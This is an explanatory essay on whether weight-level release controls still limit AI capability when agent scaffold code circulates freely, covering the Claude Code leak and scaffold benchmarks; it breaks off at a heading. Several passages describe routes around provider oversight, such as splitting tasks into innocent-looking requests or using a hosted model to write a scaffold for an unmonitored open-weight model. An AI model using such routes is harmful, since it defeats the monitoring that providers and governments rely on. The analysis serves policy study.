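# Can controls on AI model weights still limit capability when agent scaffolding code is free?

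## What are model weights, scaffolds and release controls?

Release controls on AI models are measures a developer or government uses to limit who can obtain or use a model. They are usually meant to prevent misuse, since a model that helps defenders find software flaws can also help attackers find them. Most of these controls apply to the model, especially its weights, which are the numbers a neural network learns in training. But for long or complicated tasks, people increasingly use an agent, which is a model combined with a scaffold. The scaffold is the software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and work through many steps. Scaffolds take little effort to write and many are public, which raises the question of how much controls on the model alone can still achieve.

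### Weights

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. In training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's output is wrong, so that later outputs are slightly better. The weights store whatever the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry or the programming language Python. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and train it further.

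Producing weights is expensive. The first and heaviest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure leaves out much of the spending on research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. The paper found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million research computing budget and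 about 12% of Z.ai's $216 million budget.

Staff are a large cost too. In a 2024 breakdown for models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, attributed 47–67% of development cost to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and the small remainder to energy. The sums have since grown a great deal. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. (That is the company's total bill, so it says little about the price of any one model.)

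The finished weights, though, are a set of files. Copying them takes some storage and network time, and the copy works exactly as well as the original, which is why a single leak matters so much. Weights look like a natural place to put a control because few organisations can make them, so there are few places to guard.

The expense protects a leader only for a while. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money is spent finding out what works, a competitor who learns that from the leader could get the same result at a fraction of the cost. Another shortcut is distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can work even when the stronger model's weights stay private.

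### Open release and hosted access

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives customers hosted access. Customers send requests to a server that runs the model, and they receive only its answers.

Bengio and colleagues describe seven finer levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose weights, data and code are all available without restriction. They reserve "hosted access" for use through a particular application, such as a chatbot, and treat access through an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests) as a separate level. A wider sense of "hosted access" that covers both is more useful for discussing controls, because in both cases the weights stay on the provider's servers. Bengio and colleagues also warn against treating "open-weight" and "open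 source" as the same thing. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some, such as Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences.

Developers keep more control over a hosted model after release than over one whose weights can be downloaded. The provider of a hosted model can train it to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, log use, close accounts, and fix a fault for every user at once. A person who has downloaded the weights can train away the refusals or delete the filtering code, then run the model unmonitored. The developer also can't take the release back. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere.

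*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the risks of released model weights as a problem that countries share, because those risks cross borders once the weights are released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiered release, with open weights where testing supports it and none where a developer cannot release a model safely.

Open weights also have benefits. They let researchers without hundreds of millions of dollars study a capable model, small companies adapt one to legal drafting or a minority language, and hospitals run one while keeping patient records on their own machines. A rule that stops open release loses these benefits, so it matters whether the rule improves safety.

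### A minimal scaffold

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. A scaffold is the code that lets it do these things. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, presents a working scaffold in about 60 lines of Python. Its example task involves a program, main.py, that stops with a ValueError. Python raises this error when a function receives a value it cannot use, such as the word "twelve" where it needs digits.

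The scaffold starts with a list of two texts. One explains to the model how to mark a command and how to signal that it has finished, and the other is the request to fix the error. The scaffold sends the list to the model, which replies with a little reasoning and one proposed command, such as one to print the contents of main.py. The scaffold finds the marked command, runs it on the computer's command line and captures the output. It then adds the reply and the output to the list and sends the whole list to the model again.

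The model's input now includes the faulty code, so its next command may edit the line that causes the error, and the one after that may run main.py again. If the error is still there, the error message goes into the list like any other output, and the model can try something else. Once the program runs without errors, the model issues the command "exit", which meets the stopping rule and ends the loop.

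In this arrangement, the model's only memory between rounds is the growing list, which the scaffold stores. Most of Lieret and colleagues' additions to the basic loop are meant to stop the agent getting stuck. If a command hangs, the scaffold cuts it off after 30 seconds and reports the time-out to the model. If a reply does not contain exactly one properly marked command, the scaffold sends a reminder of the format. The team's package for real work, *mini-swe-agent*, has the same design. Its core is about 100 lines long, its only tool is the command line, and it works with practically any model.

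Large commercial agents are built around the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At each step, the model outputs either a tool call or a final message to the user. The scaffold runs any tool calls and sends the results back to the model, repeating this until the model outputs a final message.

Bolin also explains that the scaffold runs on the user's computer, while the model usually runs on OpenAI's servers. The server sets one part of the prompt, the system message, but the user's side supplies the instructions and the list of tools. The user can also change the address to which Codex sends its requests, so someone who loses access to one model can use the same scaffold with any other model that has a compatible interface.

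### What developers add to the loop

Most scaffolds are more elaborate than this. Entries to SWE-bench, a benchmark that scores agents on real software bugs, range from simple loops to systems that search for relevant documents, make many attempts and review their own work. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed how scaffolds affect performance, list the usual components.

Scaffolds give the model tools such as file editors, web search and links to other software. They also manage memory, because the history of a task grows with every step and eventually reaches the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length, while other scaffolds store material outside the prompt and fetch it when a step needs it. Planning prompts ask the model to break a task into parts before it starts. In Codex, the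 model can also call a small planning tool to record its plan and revise it along the way.

A scaffold can also have the model attempt a task several times and then select among the results. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in five would then have about an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The gain is smaller in practice, because attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way and the scaffold needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A test is often enough to check a fix for a software bug, but it is much harder to judge an essay or a plan for a laboratory experiment.

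A scaffold can also pass a routine subtask to a cheaper model or use a second model to criticise the first one's output.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, put the relation between the parts into a formula. An agent is a pair, *A* = ⟨*M*, *H*⟩, where *M* is the model (or several models) and *H* is the harness, another word for the scaffold. They split *H* into six parts:

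- an interface that turns what happens in the environment into input for the model
- a manager that decides what goes into each prompt
- the control loop
- an interface that turns the model's replies into actions
- a store for the state of the task
- a layer that checks results and enforces limits

On their account an agent's performance belongs to the pairing, and a score for the model alone leaves something out.

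The line between weights and scaffold moves. Guo and colleagues note that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the weights, so the model takes over work the scaffold used to do. Gundlach and colleagues add that a company that owns both can train its model inside its own scaffold and adjust each to suit the other. They suspect, but cannot show from their data, that outsiders could not easily reproduce the resulting advantage. If they are right, a free scaffold is less useful to someone who has a different model.

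### Kinds of release control

Developers and governments have several ways to limit who gets a model or uses it:

- A developer can keep a model internal, using it for its own work and giving outsiders no access.
- It can guard the weights against theft by criminals, foreign states or its own staff, since a thief would gain everything that an open release gives away.
- Under vetted access, only approved users, such as defenders of critical infrastructure, may use the model on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers.
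- Hosted access with safeguards opens the model to the public but adds refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans.
- Under export licensing, a government requires a developer to get permission before it sends controlled technology, which may include weights, to another country.

All of these act on the weights or on access to the model. None of them reaches a scaffold on somebody else's computer.

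That gap matters less for hosted models, because even an elaborate scaffold has to send each call through the provider's servers, where the provider can filter and monitor it. A scaffold can, however, break a task into pieces that each look innocent. The worry about free scaffolds is greatest for open-weight models on private machines, where the provider can't see the calls at all.

### The argument that free scaffolds defeat release controls

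The worry can be set out in four steps:

1. Release controls restrict who can obtain or use certain models.
2. What a person can do with AI depends on the model and the scaffold together.
3. Scaffolds are free to anyone who wants them.
4. So a person without access to a restricted model can add a scaffold to one that is available, and the control may fail to keep a dangerous ability out of reach.

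The first step is true by definition, and the bug-fixing loop shows that the second is true to some degree. The third is clearly true of minimal scaffolds but less certain for elaborate ones built around a particular model. The conclusion doesn't follow from these steps, because ability could depend on both parts and still depend mostly on the model. For example, if a model proposes useless commands, a loop around it will mainly produce more useless commands.

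Let *f*(*m*, *s*) be the capability of model *m* with scaffold *s*, and let *T* be the capability threshold, the level at which a developer or government judges a model dangerous enough to restrict. Suppose a restricted model reaches *T* with an ordinary scaffold *s*₀, but an available model *m* with the same scaffold does not. The control fails if some free scaffold *s* gives *f*(*m*, *s*) ≥ *T*. This requires the gain from the better scaffold, *f*(*m*, *s*) − *f*(*m*, *s*₀), to be at least as large as the available model's original shortfall, *T* − *f*(*m*, *s*₀).

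A better scaffold may also improve the restricted model, perhaps by more. The available model could then reach the threshold even as the restricted model's lead grows. In that case, the control has failed if it was meant to keep a certain kind of attack beyond everyone's reach, but it may still be working if it was meant to give defenders a head start.

Two premises therefore need testing. The first is that scaffolds greatly improve a fixed model's performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* offers some support, finding that agents with the best outside scaffolds reliably beat minimally scaffolded models at software tasks, though Gundlach and colleagues found that the same scaffold can help one model and hinder another. The second premise is that these gains are large enough to close the gap between the models people can get and the models that controls withhold.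 Evidence for the first does not settle the second, because the gap keeps changing as developers release new open-weight models and train stronger closed ones.

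## How freely does scaffolding code circulate, and could it be restricted?

Scaffolding code circulates about as freely as any other software. Many widely used agents are open source, meaning their developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. Some companies keep their scaffolds private, but outsiders have partly reverse-engineered at least one, and in 2026 its owner published the code by mistake.

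### Open-source agents since 2023

The loop inside today's agents goes back to ReAct, a method published in 2022. It reached a much wider public in March 2023, when the developer Toran Bruce Richards put AutoGPT on GitHub, the main code-sharing website. AutoGPT gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal, had the model split it into smaller tasks and fed the result of each step into the next prompt. It often got stuck repeating steps, but anyone could read its code and run it with a paid OpenAI account. Guo and colleagues still list it among the open-source platforms for building agents, alongside newer projects such as OpenHands.

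There are now dozens of these projects. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming, and surveyed the wider market as it stood in July 2026. The table shows some of the agents they cover. (A GitHub star is a user's bookmark, so it measures interest and not quality.)

| Scaffold | Developer | Source code | Detail |
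|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Nous Research | Open | About 212,000 stars within five months of release |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | Open | About 184,000 stars |
| OpenHands | OpenHands | Open | Can also run rival companies' scaffolds |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Open | About 1.1 million lines of code |
| mini-swe-agent | Princeton and Stanford | Open | Core of about 100 lines |
| Goose | Block, now the Linux Foundation | Open | About 29,000 stars |
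| Gemini CLI | Google | Open | Google is replacing it with a closed product |
| Qwen Code | Alibaba | Open | Adapted from Gemini CLI |
| Copilot CLI | GitHub | Closed | On general release since February 2026 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Closed | Source leaked in March 2026 |

Google developed Gemini CLI in the open, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In May 2026 it announced a successor, Antigravity CLI, which it ships without source code, and in June it ended the Gemini CLI service for consumers. Google can keep its future improvements private this way, but it can't revoke the Apache licence on the older code, and Alibaba already maintains its own version of that code for its Qwen models.

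Governments have also paid for scaffolds to give them away. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The finalists combined language models with older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. When DARPA announced the winners in August 2025, four of the seven finalists had published their systems, and the other three were due to follow within weeks. DARPA wanted the volunteers and small companies who maintain much of the world's software to have these tools. The same code can help an attacker, since finding an input that reliably crashes a program is often the first step towards an attack, though much more work usually remains.

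### A shared design

Restricting the published code would do little if the people affected could easily write their own, and Barbaste and colleagues' comparison suggests that they could. All eleven agents run a version of the ReAct loop, and each deals in some way with the same seven matters: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, permissions, coordinating sub-agents, and ways for users to add features. In mini-swe-agent, the permission system amounts to limits on cost and steps, and there are no sub-agents.

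Most of the extra code in the large systems has little to do with completing tasks. Excluding tests, about three-fifths of OpenCode's code is its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and a kit for other developers. Codex has hundreds of thousands of lines for features such as network connections, plugins and voice. The code that turns a model into an agent is much smaller, and a rule against sharing it would have to cover programs about as short as a school coding exercise.

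Barbaste and colleagues also found that none of the eleven agents runs on a general-purpose framework for building agents, such as LangChain. The agents' developers write their own loops. The agents search code with ordinary text search and similar tools, not with embeddings, a technique that finds passages by similarity of meaning. So there is no specialised component, comparable to the advanced chips needed for training, that a government could control to slow everyone down.

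Developers also copy each other quickly. Barbaste and colleagues examined eight of the agents in April 2026, and by July they saw features moving between them. Codex had adopted Claude Code's exact terms for hooks (commands a user sets to run at fixed points in the loop), and it could import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands could read plugins written for Claude Code. Even a closed scaffold needs public documentation if others are to write extensions for it, and that documentation reveals part of the design.

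### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is the best-documented case of a company trying to pull scaffold code out of circulation. On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that version 2.1.88 contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program customers receive to the readable original. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's cloud storage. Shou posted the finding on X. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), within hours people had saved the complete code to several GitHub repositories, which quickly gathered tens of thousands of stars and copies.

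Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. It called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials had been exposed. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the weights of the Claude models also stayed private. This was the second such accident. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in February 2025, and Anthropic took that code down.

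The 2026 leak showed outsiders in detail how Claude Code, a leading commercial scaffold, assembles the text it sends to the model. It also revealed dozens of finished but unreleased features, including one that reviews a session for lessons to use in later ones. Programmers can add some of Claude Code's techniques to other agents from a description alone, without seeing Anthropic's code. For example, Barbaste and colleagues, who worked from the leaked code, explain that Claude Code labels each tool according to whether it is safe to run alongside others. If the model asks to read five files, the scaffold reads them simultaneously, but it runs edits one at a time.

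Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, had a different concern. He told Nolan that the code might reveal non-public details of Anthropic's internal systems, which could help skilled attackers look for ways around its safeguards. If so, a scaffold leak could weaken controls on a hosted model even if the scaffold did not make any other model more capable.

Anthropic then tried to remove the copies by sending GitHub a takedown request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. Thousands of users had made legitimate copies, known as forks, of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which does not contain the full source. The repository named in the request belonged to the same network of forks, so the request reached more of them than Anthropic intended, according to a company statement quoted by TechDefused.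 The 8,100 figure is therefore a misleading count of leaked copies, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, described the repositories as copies and adaptations of the leaked code. Within hours Anthropic had narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, according to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*.

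By then, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin had begun an overnight rewrite of Claude Code's core in Python, using Codex. Jin published the result as Claw Code, which received about 100,000 stars within days. Its makers describe it as a clean-room version, which normally means that the people writing the new program never saw the original. Jenkins doubts that the idea carries over easily to a rewrite by an AI agent, and nobody has tested the question in court. Claw Code was still online when Jenkins wrote at the end of April, and Barbaste and colleagues list it among the leading open-source agents in July. They also describe their copy of the original Claude Code as a "circulated" snapshot, which suggests that the leaked code was still circulating then.

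The removal requests therefore took down some direct copies on one website but did not make the code or its design scarce. It is harder to say how much anyone gained from the code, because stars don't show whether Claw Code works as well as Claude Code. The leak also exposed only the code as it stood in March. By July Anthropic was shipping version 2.1.206, and outsiders had no source for whatever it had changed since then.

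### Scaffolds that models write

Jin's rewrite took one developer and a coding agent one night. Anthropic reportedly builds Claude Code in a similar way, using the tool to write around 90% of its own code. If models can write scaffolds, restricting the existing ones does little to limit supply, because anyone with a capable model can have it write a new one.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, studied a more demanding version of this, in which a "builder" model designs a scaffold to make a weaker "target" model better at a particular task. The target's weights never change. The tasks came from four sets of questions about what characters know, believe and want, such as where someone will look for an object that another person moved while they were out of the room. The builder worked inside an ordinary coding agent (Cursor, Claude Code or Codex) and went through the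 following loop:

1. The builder reads a file of rules, an example of how to call the target model, and 195 sample questions with their answers, equal to 5% of the full set.
2. It writes a scaffold, which may contain prompts, checks, worked examples or ordinary code that solves part of the problem directly.
3. It runs the target model inside the scaffold on the sample questions and measures the accuracy.
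4. It looks at the questions the target got wrong, revises the scaffold and tests it again.
5. When it is satisfied, it submits the scaffold, and a person runs it on the full set of 3,900 questions.

The builder wants the scaffold *S* that maximises Acc(*S*, *M*; *T*), the accuracy of target model *M* on the test questions *T*. It can't see those questions, so it instead maximises Acc(*S*, *M*; *V*), the accuracy on the sample *V*. This works only if the builder can learn something general about the task from the sample. A scaffold that memorised the 195 sample answers would score perfectly on *V* but barely improve accuracy on *T*.

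If the target often makes mistakes about who was in the room, the builder can identify the problem from the wrong answers and write a short program to track each character's entrances and exits instead. Qian and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from changes like this, which shift unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, and from forcing answers into the right format. The best scaffold nearly doubled the target's accuracy.

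For restrictions on supply, which models can build scaffolds matters more than the size of that gain. Stronger builders and more reasoning effort generally produced better scaffolds, so withholding the best models might deny people the best scaffolds. But the builders also included GPT-5.4-mini, the small model that served as the main target, and every combination of builder and coding agent produced a net gain, so a person does not need a restricted model to get a useful scaffold. They could also build one with a hosted model and run it around an open-weight model on a private machine. The hosted model's provider would see only a request to write software, which is what most users of coding agents ask for.

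An automated system can also develop a scaffold from a very simple starting point. Barbaste and colleagues describe Agentic Harness Engineering, a system by Lin and colleagues that begins with a scaffold about as simple as mini-swe-agent. It repeatedly examines records of the agent's behavior and revises the scaffold. It can change the tools, the memory, the arrangement of sub-agents and the middleware (code that intercepts messages as they pass through the loop). When Lin and colleagues tested the components separately, the tools, middleware and long-term memory accounted for the improvement, while the system prompt alone did not. The finished scaffold also worked with models from other families, so one successful search could produce a scaffold for many users.

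Both methods depend on feedback. Qian and colleagues gave their builder an answer key, and Lin and colleagues used software bugs, which tests can check. In fields where attempts are harder to judge, the supply of good scaffolds may depend more on human experts, whose work would be easier to keep private.

### What is harder to copy

The best scaffolds may not be free. Barbaste and colleagues describe scaffolds as strategic infrastructure that companies now "buy, rebrand, and gate". They cite SpaceX's agreement in June 2026 to pay $60 billion for Cursor, a company best known for its coding agent. Much of that price must have been for customers, staff and data, so it is weak evidence of the value of the code alone. Still, a developer may keep its most effective scaffold for internal use, and a survey of public projects would miss it.

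Running an elaborate scaffold can also be expensive, even if the code is free. Anthropic reported that a research system in which one agent directs several others used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Tokens are the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Gundlach and colleagues expect costs to rise further as companies use more computing power to optimise their scaffolds and combine more models to handle longer tasks. An individual might then be able to download a leading scaffold but not afford to run it at full strength. Cost would be less of an obstacle for a well-funded criminal group, and very little of one for a state.

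The third difficulty is that a model and its scaffold are closely tuned to each other. Gundlach and colleagues point out that to match this, an outsider would have to train a model on someone else's private scaffold, which they consider prohibitively expensive. They also think tuning could make a company's newer models work worse in other people's scaffolds. If so, a copy of Claude Code would be much less useful with a model other than Claude.

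However, developers of open-weight models can tune their models to a scaffold in the same way. Alibaba has Qwen Code and Moonshot has Kimi CLI, both open-source agents tied to models whose weights the companies have released. Nothing prevents such a company from training its next model inside its own scaffold, or inside one that borrows from Claude Code, and then publishing both the weights and the scaffold. The company would pay for the training, and everyone else would get the model and its matching scaffold for free.

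### Scaffold security

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that securing scaffolds may be as important as securing models, although people discuss it far less. They base this on their finding that the choice of scaffold can greatly change a model's performance and cost. If a private scaffold has effects that large, its theft could spread a dangerous ability even if the model's weights stay secure.

They think the harm from theft depends on how closely the scaffold and model fit together. If a scaffold works well only with one model, a thief needs both, and stealing either alone does limited damage. If it is powerful with any model, a leak could improve many models at once, including open-weight models whose developers never planned for it. Their data offer some support for both possibilities. Besides the mixed effects already mentioned, they found a scaffold for scientific tasks that made every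 model they compared more accurate and cheaper to run.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that companies make their scaffolds depend on tools or services that only AI companies or other legitimate organisations can access, so that a stolen copy would be missing important parts. That could protect a future scaffold with some unusual advantage, such as a private database of software flaws. It would not restrict the public agents that already work with almost any model, and a thief with a capable coding agent could try to write replacements for the missing parts.

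The Claude Code leak made it possible to test which case applies to a leading commercial scaffold. Someone could run several open-weight models in both the leaked code and a simple public agent, with the same tasks and budget. A large gain from the leaked code across all the models would mean that Anthropic had lost something useful to anyone with a model. A small gain would suggest that most of Claude Code's value lies in Claude, or in techniques that public scaffolds already use.

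## How much can a scaffold raise what a fixed model can do?

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran a similar test with the version of Claude Code that Anthropic ships instead of the leaked one. They ran four models in both Claude Code and mini-swe-agent on the same few hundred software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. The average success rates in the two scaffolds differed by 0.2 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 did 2 points better in Claude Code. Two open-weight Qwen models did 1 to 2 points worse, a difference small enough to be chance. On this kind of task, someone who put an open-weight model into Claude Code would have gained little or nothing over using mini-swe-agent, which is free and about 100 lines long.

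Other measurements found much larger effects, with a change of scaffold shifting a fixed model's score by 28 points, and in one case by 44. A 2023 estimate put the benefit of one agent scaffold at about the same as training the model with ten times as much computing power. The results differ mostly because the studies compared different things, and partly because of chance.

### Compute-equivalent gain

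Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because gaining five points on one test can require a bigger improvement than gaining ten on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts improvements into a common unit, the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with a scaffold as a model trained with a larger amount *C*′ would without one, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

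Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's score on some benchmark, and that a model scores 40 on its own and 47 with a scaffold. The developer would need 10^0.7 (about 5) times as much training compute to gain the same 7 points without the scaffold, so the scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of about 5.

The result depends on the benchmark as well as the scaffold. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points, the same 7-point improvement would be worth 10^1.4, or about 25 times the compute. On a test where more training barely helps, even a modest scaffold has a very large compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues' most extreme figure reflects this. Training a model on examples of people following instructions was worth more than 3,900 times the compute on instruction-following tests, but had no benefit on many other language tests.

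Davidson and colleagues used published results, rather than new experiments, to estimate the gains from techniques that improve a model after its main training. They found that most techniques improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many of the techniques cost nothing extra to run, but some made each use of the model about 100 times more expensive. Epoch AI's article of the same title puts the gains at "5 to 20x" for less than 1% of the training cost, but later gives a typical range of 5 to 30.

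These figures are weaker evidence about free scaffolds than they seem, because many of the techniques change the weights. Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The survey covered three techniques that count as scaffolding in the strict sense, but only one, an agent called LATS, had enough data for an estimate. LATS scored as well on short programming problems as a model with more than 10 times the training compute, but it cost about 80 times as much to run as the ordinary prompting that Davidson and colleagues compared it with.

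Developers have since built some of the other gains into the models. In 2023, asking a model to think step by step improved results on many benchmarks as much as using more than 9 times the compute would have. Developers now train reasoning models to think this way without being asked, so a scaffold that adds the instruction today would probably achieve much less.

### Experiments with large gains

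Later researchers have mostly reported plain differences in score. The UK AI Security Institute compared, over time, the SWE-bench score of the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop with that of the strongest model in the best scaffold built by outsiders. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The wording suggests a relative increase, which would turn a score of 40% into about 56%. Historically, a new model in the simple loop did not match the best agent from the previous generation, so a good scaffold raised scores at least as much as a new generation of models did.

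In the institute's most recent tests, from 2025, the two records converged, but the institute could not tell why. Scaffolds may have begun to matter less, the benchmark may have been running out of unsolved tasks, or scaffold developers may have needed more time to adapt to the newest models.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested newer models on a different kind of work. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps to answer them. Starace used three scaffolds:

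- a standard ReAct loop
- a design in which a planner divides up the task, an actor works through the parts and a rater reviews progress
- a design in which the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out

Five models were each meant to attempt 139 questions three times in each scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffold, at 28 points on the harder questions. The gap for GPT-5.5 on the same questions was 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the data contradicted this. Among the three Claude models, the strongest gained the most from the two planning scaffolds on the harder questions.

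The 28-point figure is uncertain, however. It leaves out attempts affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, and counting those as wrong answers cuts the gap to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than the planning. Anyone could add a search tool to a ReAct loop in a few lines. Starace also left the models' built-in reasoning switched off because of its cost, which may have favoured scaffolds that make the model write out a plan. The best of three scores minus the worst can never be negative, so even three identical scaffolds would usually show some gap.

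*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap on CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and answer questions about the results. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold that researchers wrote for this benchmark, and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex. But Claude Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent, where it solved every task, compared with 92.3% in Claude Code and 82.1% in OpenCode.

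In the logs, GPT-5.4 tried to read the answer off an image of a figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of Codex runs, which helps explain the 44-point difference between the two scaffolds. This usually worked after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time as a fallback after the model had abandoned the code. On one task, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent missed a script one folder deeper than it had looked and took its answer from an unrelated file. So the 44 points mostly measure how much a scaffold can lower a capable model's score. They are weak evidence that Codex adds much beyond what another decent scaffold would, since GPT-5.4 also solved 84.6% of the tasks in OpenCode, though with a higher reasoning setting.

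### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

Success rates usually differ little between scaffolds that all work reasonably well. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, the success rates in any two scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. The number of tokens used per solved task differed more, by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had a typical way of failing that was the same with both models. OpenCode tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out, while OpenHands tended to reach its turn limit.

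METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. It usually runs the models in its own ReAct loop or in a scaffold called Triframe, which gets advice before each step, generates several possible actions and has copies of the model rate them. Some readers suspected that METR was underestimating models by not using the commercial scaffolds, on which companies have spent far more effort, and this gave METR a reason to make the same kind of comparison.

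In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. It then randomly resampled the results many times to see how much the rankings depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR also considered whether the commercial scaffolds had run out of tokens. It quadrupled Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed. A more likely problem is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan after it had turned out badly, apparently to finish its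 to-do list. METR thinks better prompting could improve the results moderately.

The test could have missed a moderate effect. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI tuned for coding, though it doubts that GPT-5-Codex would have more than doubled the time horizon. Even a doubling would be substantial, because the UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles roughly every eight months.

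Most of these comparisons don't rerun the same model in the same scaffold as a control. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single pass through the benchmark could vary by 2.2 to 6 points with nothing changed. They warn that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

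Liu and Han built their experiment around this control. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, and repeated at least some of the runs for every model. No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically switched the outcome between success and failure on 13% of them, and running the same scaffold again also changed 13%. On the larger set of easier tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of their twelve comparisons.

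Liu and Han did find exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 percentage points with one Qwen model. The model's replies sometimes hit a length limit and broke off, and OpenCode did not ask the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in both of its runs, while mini-swe-agent solved 21 and 20, a lead of about 14 points. On the easier tasks, the two scaffolds were within 2 points of each other with that model. A scaffold effect that appears only on hard tasks would matter for dangerous abilities, which are also likely to involve hard tasks. But 45 tasks are too few to measure it well. They calculate that a test of that size would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

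Further work on a scaffold does not necessarily improve a model's performance. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran a fixed model in 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. The score did not improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled.

### Why the results disagree

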